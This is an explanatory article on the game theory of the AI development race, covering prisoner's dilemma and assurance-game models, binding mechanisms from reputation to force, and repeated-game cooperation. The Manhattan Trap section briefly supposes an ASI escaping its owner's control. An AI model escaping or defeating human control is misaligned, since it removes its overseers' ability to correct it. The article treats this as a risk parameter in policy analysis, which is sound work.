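# Binding the participants in an AI race: when voluntary norms hold and when coercion is needed

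## What does it mean to bind someone in a race?

An AI race is a contest between developers of advanced artificial intelligence in which each can improve its chance of winning by moving faster, and can move faster by skimping on safety. The developers may be companies seeking customers and investment, or states seeking military and economic advantage. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft and checking that it behaves as its makers intend. This takes time and money, so a developer that cuts it gains ground on one that does not. If all of them cut it, their relative positions stay the same, but their systems are more dangerous for everyone.

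A party *defects* when it goes faster or less safely than a shared norm or agreement allows, whether or not it signed anything. A *binding mechanism* is anything that makes a party better off keeping a promise or rule than breaking it. Fear of a bad reputation can do that, and so can the threat of a military strike.

At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) lead the race. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba follow months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The research group Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In September, Western experts estimated the lag at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have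 the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could reach nine. The two governments are racing too. Washington restricts China's access to the best chips and the machines that make them. Beijing uses state policy and capital to spread Chinese models that anyone can download, according to a November report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

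### Two developers, two choices

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or to rush. Points measure how good the outcome is for each developer. If both are careful, each gets 3 points. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it takes the market and gets 5, and the careful one gets 0.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
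| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A rushes | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both rush is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) recounts that the mathematician John Nash proposed this concept in 1951 as a general solution for games. Joint care is not an equilibrium, because either developer gains 2 points by switching to rushing. Even if A and B agreed beforehand to take care, each would still have that incentive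 to rush.

Only the order of the payoffs matters here, not their exact values, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes about its own version of the table. The order changes if the lone rusher gets 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a rushed system is likely to fail in ways that hurt its maker too. Each developer then does better by being careful if the other is careful (3 rather than 2), but still does better by rushing if the other rushes (1 rather than 0). Joint care and joint rushing are now both equilibria, which makes this an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt.

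A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will be careful, care is worth 3*p* to A on average, and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Care is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

People who study AI competition disagree about which game describes it. Axios called it a prisoner's dilemma in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), which game applies depends largely on how likely a shared disaster is.

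### Who would keep a bargain

A *conditional cooperator* holds back as long as it believes the others do. An *unwilling defector* prefers to race even if all the others hold back. In a single meeting, a developer that gets 2 for rushing alone is a conditional cooperator, and one that gets 5 is an unwilling defector. The prospect of meeting the same rival again can lead an unwilling defector to hold back.

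Some unwilling defectors would like an agreement and would then break it, while others do not want one. The experimental game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how the second case can happen. In each round, a player who cuts corners alone gets 2.4, two who both cut corners get 2 each, two who are both safe get 1 each, and a player who is safe alone gets 0.6. On these payoffs, both players do better when both cut corners than when both are safe, so they have no reason to negotiate. Game theorists call this Deadlock. But the experiment adds a risk of losing everything, which builds up as a player cuts corners. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, and two who never are expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Joint safety therefore has the higher expected score once the risk passes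 about 13 percent, so whether a party wants an agreement can depend on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

Now let B promise to be careful. Suppose first that both developers are conditional cooperators. The promise raises A's estimate of *p*, and if that estimate passes one half, A becomes careful too. B then gets 3 by keeping its promise and only 2 by breaking it, so the promise holds without enforcement.

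If B's payoff is 5 again, the same promise doesn't change its incentives, and A will ignore the promise if it knows them. Reassuring B that A will be careful makes things slightly worse, because B gains 2 points by rushing against a careful rival but only 1 by rushing against a rival that also rushes.

One participant who is unwilling to be careful is also enough to make a willing one rush. If A is a conditional cooperator and thinks the chance that B will rush is more than one half, A rushes too. A penalty that restrains B therefore also makes it safe for A to be careful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related point about China in September. He wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

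It is hard to tell conditional cooperators from unwilling defectors by what they say. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios, they said no lab could risk slowing down alone. On September 12, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace. Conditional cooperators would say such things, but an unwilling defector could also say them, without giving anything up, while it waited for a collective slowdown it did not expect.

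Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a test that day: OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government, and if they did not, the public would know that they were angling for rules that favor them. But a sincere conditional cooperator would also refuse to slow down while it doubted that its other rivals would do the same. An observer would therefore learn little from a company's failure to slow down, although a decision to slow down would be informative.

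### Gaining by giving up a choice

If a party's words do not change what it wants to do, it may be able to change its own incentives. The classic treatment is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. Its second chapter, first published as the article *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), describes a buyer haggling over a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves nothing, because the seller can see that he would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now be a bad deal for him, so by limiting his own choices he has left the seller to take $16,000 or lose the sale. In a later note, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea at work throughout five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

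The house buyer binds himself to get a lower price from the seller, but two developers in a prisoner's dilemma can use the same device to help each other. Suppose each deposits 3 points with a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who rushes. A developer who rushes alone now gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would get if both were careful. If both rush, each gets 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 it would get by being careful while the other rushes. Each developer therefore does better by being careful, whatever the other does, and ends up with 3 points instead of 1. Any deposit above 2 works if the third party catches every breach. If it catches only half, the deposit has to be above 4.

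Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a company that no one could sue. A company that can be made to pay for a breach can make promises that others will believe.

A developer that binds itself while its rival stays free gets 0, so in a dilemma the useful commitment is a promise to be careful if the rival is too. The commitment must also be visible, because a party can pledge its reputation only if outsiders can see both the promise and the result. Where they cannot, Schelling suggests writing the bargain in terms of something they can observe. The first step of the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) serves this purpose by giving outside evaluators access to an AI company much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone, which it could do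 at modest risk because letting inspectors in does not by itself slow a company down.

Finally, someone else must hold the commitment and refuse to release the person or company that made it. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A safety pledge that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is even weaker, because the company doesn't have to pay anyone to get out of it.

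### Seven binding mechanisms, from mild to severe

The table lists the main mechanisms in order of force, meaning how well each can work on a party that does not want to cooperate.

| Mechanism | What the target can lose | Who applies it | Does it need the target's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | The trust of customers, recruits and partners | Anyone watching | No, but the target must care about their opinion |
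| Reciprocity | The other side's restraint | The other party | No, but the target must value that restraint |
| Peer sanctions | Membership, shared information, standing | Other companies or states, acting together | Usually, because the target has to join the group |
| Contract | Deposits, damages | A court or arbitrator | Yes when signing, no afterwards |
| Law | Money, licenses, liberty | A state, within its own reach | No |
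| Denial of inputs | Chips, equipment, electricity | Suppliers and the states that control them | No |
| Force | Data centers, and more | A state | No |

The order does not reflect how much each one hurts. A company may lose more from a scandal than from a fine. In the example, all that matters is whether a rusher can expect to lose more than 2 points.

Reputation can work without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says that those companies then took much more interest in those practices. This is a chief executive's account of their own company's influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the method but warns that applicants may praise a practice to fit in, and so mislead the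 rival about how much it matters to recruits. Peer sanctions also face a legal difficulty, because competitors who agree to limit their output may breach competition law. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

A law binds its target whether or not the target agrees. Amodei now wants binding rules for the most advanced models, similar to those for aviation safety. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, is already law, but Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that it is not enough on its own. A treaty between states is more like a contract than a law, because a state has to consent to it. No court above the state can make it pay for a breach.

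Unlike a penalty, denying inputs takes away some of the target's means to race but leaves it as eager to race as before. The main case is American limits on chip sales to China, which Amodei wants to keep while the United States seeks China's cooperation on safety. Force can work either way, since a strike removes the means to race and the threat of a strike changes the incentives. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals that would sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers.

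Whoever makes such threats has a commitment problem too. Carrying out a threat often hurts the threatener as well, and once the threat has failed to deter, the threatener has no reason to go through with it. The target can work this out in advance. Schelling advises leaving little room for discretion and, where possible, dividing one large threat into many small ones, so that the first few breaches show that punishment follows. A regulator that can fine a company for each missed report is well placed to do this, unlike a state whose only threat is to bomb a data center.

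## Is the AI race one in which each side gains by breaking ranks?

How much a developer gains by racing while its rivals hold back determines whether a promise of restraint needs a penalty behind it or only good evidence that the other side will keep its word. Researchers have built several models to work this out, mostly with states as the players. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most mental work, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far surpass them.

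### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

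Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/*µ*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or stay fully safe if that number is 1 or more.

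More teams therefore means less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so its own shortcuts are less likely to cause the disaster. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries in 2020, although far fewer are near the front now.

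Knowledge of capabilities can also raise the risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1. A higher *µ* means skill matters more relative to shortcuts.

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1 | *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only when all the teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. Openness is therefore usually more dangerous than secrecy, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill counts for little. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, because a weak winner becomes less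 likely.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 chance alone decides the race, and as *m* grows the better performer becomes certain to win. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Openness can reduce or increase the danger in their model, since two states may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners. In the main case they plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time.

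They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately concluded that it was far behind. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the Space Race. South Africa's secret bomb program set off no race. The cases were chosen to fit the model, and building too many missiles is not the same as skipping safety work. Still, the missile case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can lead a state to build far more weapons than that rival has.

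This is a problem for any agreement that relies on inspections, because evidence that a rival is keeping its word may also reveal how close it is in the race. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, since it makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

### What does a lone racer gain?

The dispute over which game describes the race concerns a starker choice, whether or not to hold back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organization RAND, gives the simplest version. Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first, getting *A* while the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with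 probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. The two countries agree on all of these values.

A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*. Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second, so the country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c* by accelerating. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and an assurance game when *c* is 3. The report therefore describes both games, despite its title.

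In either game, joint acceleration is an equilibrium. Once one country accelerates, both incur *c* anyway, so the other loses nothing by accelerating too. This assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits. They also let the game run in rounds until AGI arrives, with each country earning some income per round. If accelerating alone earns more than joint restraint, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a careful country gives up income as well as a better chance at the prize.

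An essay of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, puts the same comparison in terms of the probability *q* that the winner loses control of its ASI. If nobody builds ASI, both sides get 0. Winning is worth *W*, and losing control is worth −*D*. Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is below zero when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10 percent if loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large. The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who held that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The threshold does not depend on how terrible it would be to lose the race, which was Ash's worry, because a side whose rival holds back cannot lose.

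The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation should be possible given the lab leaders' own views. At a risk of 10 percent, this conclusion holds only if they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader replied that building ASI quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If that makes winning a quarter as good as doom is bad, the risk would have to be at least 20 percent for the conclusion to hold.

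Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the usual case for racing in *Against racing to AGI* and change one payoff at a time.

| Reason for the change | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
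| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the danger | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Making a joint race worse does not remove the prisoner's dilemma, because a lone racer still gets 4 instead of 3. The temptation to race alone goes away only if that reward shrinks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why it might. A slightly better AI may not be enough to overpower a rival that is close behind, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. The last step, from 3 to 5, is less convincing because it assumes that cooperation would work.

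*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the racers' premise that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this makes racing dangerous. If the premise is true, China and Russia would see an American ASI project as a threat to their survival and would have a reason to attack it before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. And whoever did control it could override the checks and balances of their own democracy. A state faces these dangers even if it races alone, so they reduce the payoff from racing while the other side holds back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

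Their argument works best against someone who wants to race for military dominance. It does not show that the dangers outweigh the prize, because they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a rival might not dare to attack a nuclear power. A government could also race for economic reasons without accepting the premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar case and adds that even parties trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

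### Four outcomes

The most detailed attempt to find where one game turns into another is by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states choose once between racing to ASI and pausing. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything. At 0 the loser does just as well, as long as the winner's ASI is safe.
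- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, is how much luck there is in who wins.

If the winner raced, its ASI has a 15 percent chance of escaping control, in which case both states lose *C*. A winner that paused avoids this risk, but pausing sets a state back by 0.15 on the scale used for the capability gap.

Suppose two states are equal, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time, but 15 percent of those wins are catastrophes. Under the paper's formulas, racing is better for that state if *C* is below about 1.6. If the other state is racing, pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

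If one state has a lead of 0.2, it can pause and still be slightly ahead of a laggard that races, beating it 62 percent of the time. When the leader pauses, the laggard wins 38 percent of the time if it races but only 12 percent if it also pauses. So for some range of *C*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

| Outcome | Name in the paper | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
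| Both race | Preemption | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Subversion | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause only if they trust each other | Trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | Safe Harmony | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

With this lead, a lack of trust never prevents a joint pause, because once *C* is high enough for the laggard to want one, the leader will pause regardless.

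In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. This is some evidence of how a lagging AI developer might behave, but the players were risking only points in a game.

More uncertainty makes restraint easier, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. With *W* = 0.7 and *σ* at 0.1, the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9.

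The 15 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. In one, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. In an older survey, the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. Neither result measures how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, the quantity used in the model. At 5 percent, the thresholds for equal states become 2.9 and 5.2, so it takes more fear to make a joint pause possible, but less to make a state pause alone.

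The model's assumptions also favor moratoriums. In its formulas, a pause carries no risk, and when both states pause, one of them still wins with a safe ASI, so a pause is more like careful development than a ban. There is also no penalty for delay, so both states always prefer a joint pause to a joint race, though a government that badly wanted the benefits of ASI soon might not. And each state moves only once, unlike the developers in *To regulate or not* (2019), who choose between safe and unsafe work round after round.

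### An instrument for each outcome

Roussel and colleagues do not say which instrument each outcome calls for. The matching that follows is an inference from their model.

If both states would pause anyway, neither needs a penalty or even a promise. The pause could still fail if one of them stops believing in the danger, so the useful tools are joint research on the risks and prompt reports of accidents.

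If each side would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too, both are conditional cooperators, and verification is the main tool. Each needs evidence of whether the other has paused, early enough to respond if it has not. Penalties can add reassurance but are not essential.

Where both sides would race, verification alone would only confirm that the other is racing, so they also need a penalty. For equal states with *C* = 1, racing while the other pauses gains a state about 0.07, so a guaranteed penalty larger than that makes a joint pause stable. Making each state pause whatever the other does takes a penalty of about 0.22. Since both prefer a joint pause to a joint race in this model, they should be willing to agree on the penalty in advance. If they would rather both race, as in Deadlock, they will not agree to a penalty, and someone else has to impose it. A government can impose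 one on companies, but states may have to rely on threats against each other, such as sabotage of a rival's data centers.

If the laggard races even when the leader pauses, it is unwilling to cooperate, so reassuring it is useless. The leader can penalize the laggard, pay it to pause or take away its means of racing. With a lead of 0.2 and *C* = 2, the laggard gains only about 0.09 by racing, so a payment worth a tenth of the prize would be enough to stop it. *The IAEA Solution* models a similar bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one type of technology. When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain avoids a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two.

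Denying chips to the laggard makes it less likely to win by racing while the leader pauses. If the lead widens from 0.2 to 0.5, the laggard's chance of winning this way falls from 38 percent to 3 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from nearly 6 percent to less than half a percent. Some laggards do not need to be denied chips. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

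A government may wrongly assume that a rival will race no matter what, when the rival would hold back if others did. By racing to stay ahead, the government can then provoke the rival into racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in an inevitable race may be self-fulfilling for this reason. Even a correct assessment can become outdated as AI grows more capable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two tied firms pause when their AI is slightly too capable to be safe but race when it is far beyond that point.

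### What do leaders believe?

The main weakness of all these models is that their payoffs are assumptions. Nobody has measured *C*, *W* or *A* − *B*, and small changes in these values can turn one game into another. Even correct values would not settle the question, because leaders act on what they believe the payoffs to be.

The RAND model and the one by Roussel and colleagues both assume that the two sides see the danger the same way. If their views differ, the outcome can change completely. If one of the two equal states in the earlier example believes that *C* is 10 and the other believes that it is 1, the first pauses whatever its rival does and the second races, even though neither has a lead. If the more worried state believes that *C* is 5 instead, it would pause if its rival did, but it knows that its rival will race, so it races too. Persuading one government of the danger may therefore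 achieve little until the other is persuaded as well.

It is also unclear whose beliefs count. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state is not a single player, and that an American administration has to think about the next presidential election. A company's chief executive may value being first for reasons that shareholders and the public do not share.

They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In polls that year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and 61 percent of Americans thought it a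 threat to humanity. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results. In November, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

This shows that fear of losing control went from the fringe to official documents in little more than a year. It is weaker evidence that the fear is still growing, because most of it dates from 2023 and 2024 and none of the polls repeats the same question over time. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. More recent polls suggest that the American public is still worried. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites one from February 2026 in which 63 percent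 said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. But the public does not decide whether to race. Little of the evidence is about China, either. The same essay mentions that Xi Jinping referred to loss of control in a recent speech, but says this is hard for an outsider to interpret.

Such statements are also an unreliable guide to *C* because it is the ratio of the harm from uncontrolled ASI to the value of winning. As AI becomes more capable, leaders may both fear it more and want it more, in which case *C* need not rise. A government slowing its own developers while a rival was close behind would be better evidence that *C* had risen. None of the official actions that Roussel and colleagues list required a government to give up much competitive advantage, and they describe the room for a moratorium as limited for now.

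## Why do repeated dealings make promises hold?

In most of the models above, each side chooses only once. Real developers choose again with every AI system they train, and each can respond to what a rival did last time. This can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How patient must a developer be?

A and B now play the first section's prisoner's dilemma round after round. In each round, a player earns 5 points for rushing alone (*T*, the temptation), 3 when both are careful (*R*) and 1 when both rush (*P*). Each promises to be careful until the other rushes, and to rush forever after that, a strategy game theorists call *grim trigger*.

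Whether A keeps the promise depends on its discount factor, *δ*, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The discount factor reflects impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If A values a guaranteed payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a next round, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

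Keeping the promise gives A *R* in every round, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it gives *T* once and *P* in every later round, which adds up to *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is at least as good if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. A developer with a discount factor of 0.8 gets 15 by keeping the promise and 9 by breaking it. At 0.3, it gets about 4.3 by keeping it and 5.4 by breaking it. This result holds only if the future is open-ended, because nobody could punish a breach in a known last round.

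No punishment within the game could lower the threshold further, since a developer can always get at least 1 by rushing. A milder punishment may still be enough. If both developers rush for only two rounds after a breach and then go back to being careful, the threshold is about 0.62.

Above the threshold, a developer that would be an unwilling defector in a single meeting has the same reason to keep a bargain as a conditional cooperator. Each developer has its own discount factor, so the less patient one determines whether the bargain holds. Repetition gives no reason for restraint to a developer that prefers joint racing to joint restraint, as in Deadlock. Its *R* is below its *P*, so the formula gives a threshold above 1, which no discount factor can reach.

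### Breaches that stay hidden

So far B has noticed a breach at once. Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but they may not learn for months that it skipped a safety test. If B takes *k* rounds to find out, A gets *T* in each of them and the punishment starts only afterwards. Breaking the promise is then worth (1 − *δ*ᵏ)*T*/(1 − *δ*) + *δ*ᵏ*P*/(1 − *δ*), and A keeps its word only if

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

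| Rounds in which the defector gains | Lowest discount factor that supports restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

The quantity *δ*ᵏ is the weight that A gives today to payoffs at the time punishment begins. In the example, this weight must be at least one half for the promise to hold, however long a round lasts. A developer that expects a breach to be discovered in two years must therefore care at least half as much about its position then as about its position now. Inspections that reveal a breach sooner can make a promise hold without a larger penalty.

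### The folk theorem

The general result is the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than the worst payoff the others can force on them can be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version in which players discount the future and every threat is credible, meaning that the punishers would want to carry it out. This version holds for any two-player game, and for games with three or more players if their payoffs can vary independently enough.

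This makes the theorem a weak guide to what will happen. In the example, patient developers may settle on joint care or on permanent racing, which is an equilibrium at every discount factor. They could also take turns rushing, so that each alternates between payoffs of 5 and 0. That arrangement can hold at a discount factor as low as 0.25, which is too low to sustain joint care, but one developer still rushes in every round.

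Fudenberg and Maskin later called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. When AI companies expect to deal with each other for a long time, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. They also need a reason to expect restraint from each other, such as a public agreement or a habit of trust.

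### What reputation adds

A company also deals with recruits, customers, suppliers and governments, many of them for the first time, and they can punish it for what it did to others. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed two ways this can sustain cooperation among self-interested people who keep changing partners.

If players know only what has happened to them, they can still punish a defector by defecting against everyone they meet afterwards. Defection then spreads until it comes back to whoever started it. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that the threat of such contagion can sustain cooperation even with a little noise. But one player who defects no matter what would set off the contagion.

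In the other, each player carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes systematically with the player's conduct. With such labels, a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome. A published safety record could work more like this for an AI company, if outsiders trust whoever keeps the record.

Online marketplaces show how this trust can fail. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes how eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. Buyers who expected retaliation had a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers. AI companies that publicly judge each other's safety may have the same reason to keep quiet, which is an argument for having outsiders judge them instead.

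*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2018) surveys laboratory experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one experiment it reanalyzes, people in groups of four changed partners at random and could see what everyone had done. In the second round, 89 percent cooperated with a new partner who had just cooperated with someone else, and 62 percent with one who had just defected. When the partner stayed the same, the figures were 96 and 40 percent. People acted on reputation, but they reacted more strongly to what a partner had done to them. In another experiment, members of groups of six and 14 knew only their own history, and cooperation fell to about the level seen when people meet only once.

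Shunning is also a weaker threat in a race than in a market. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* calls exclusion a powerful threat in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately. A trader can't cheat people who refuse to deal with him, but an AI developer shunned by its peers can keep racing at their expense. Its reputation restrains it only if it needs something from the people who think badly of it.

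### Punishing the innocent

Evidence of a breach is often ambiguous. A rival's sudden progress may come from skipped safety work or from a good idea. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a similar problem in cartels. The members agree to limit their output, but none can see how much the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which falls if someone cheats but also if demand is weak.

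The firms can sustain the cartel by choosing a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed time before limiting output again. A firm that cheats gains at once but makes a price war more likely, and the firms set their output so that the expected loss offsets the gain. In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. The firms carry them out even though they know the others haven't cheated, because if they stopped responding to low prices, each would have a reason to cheat.

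In one illustration, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars. Green and Porter say these values are close to estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

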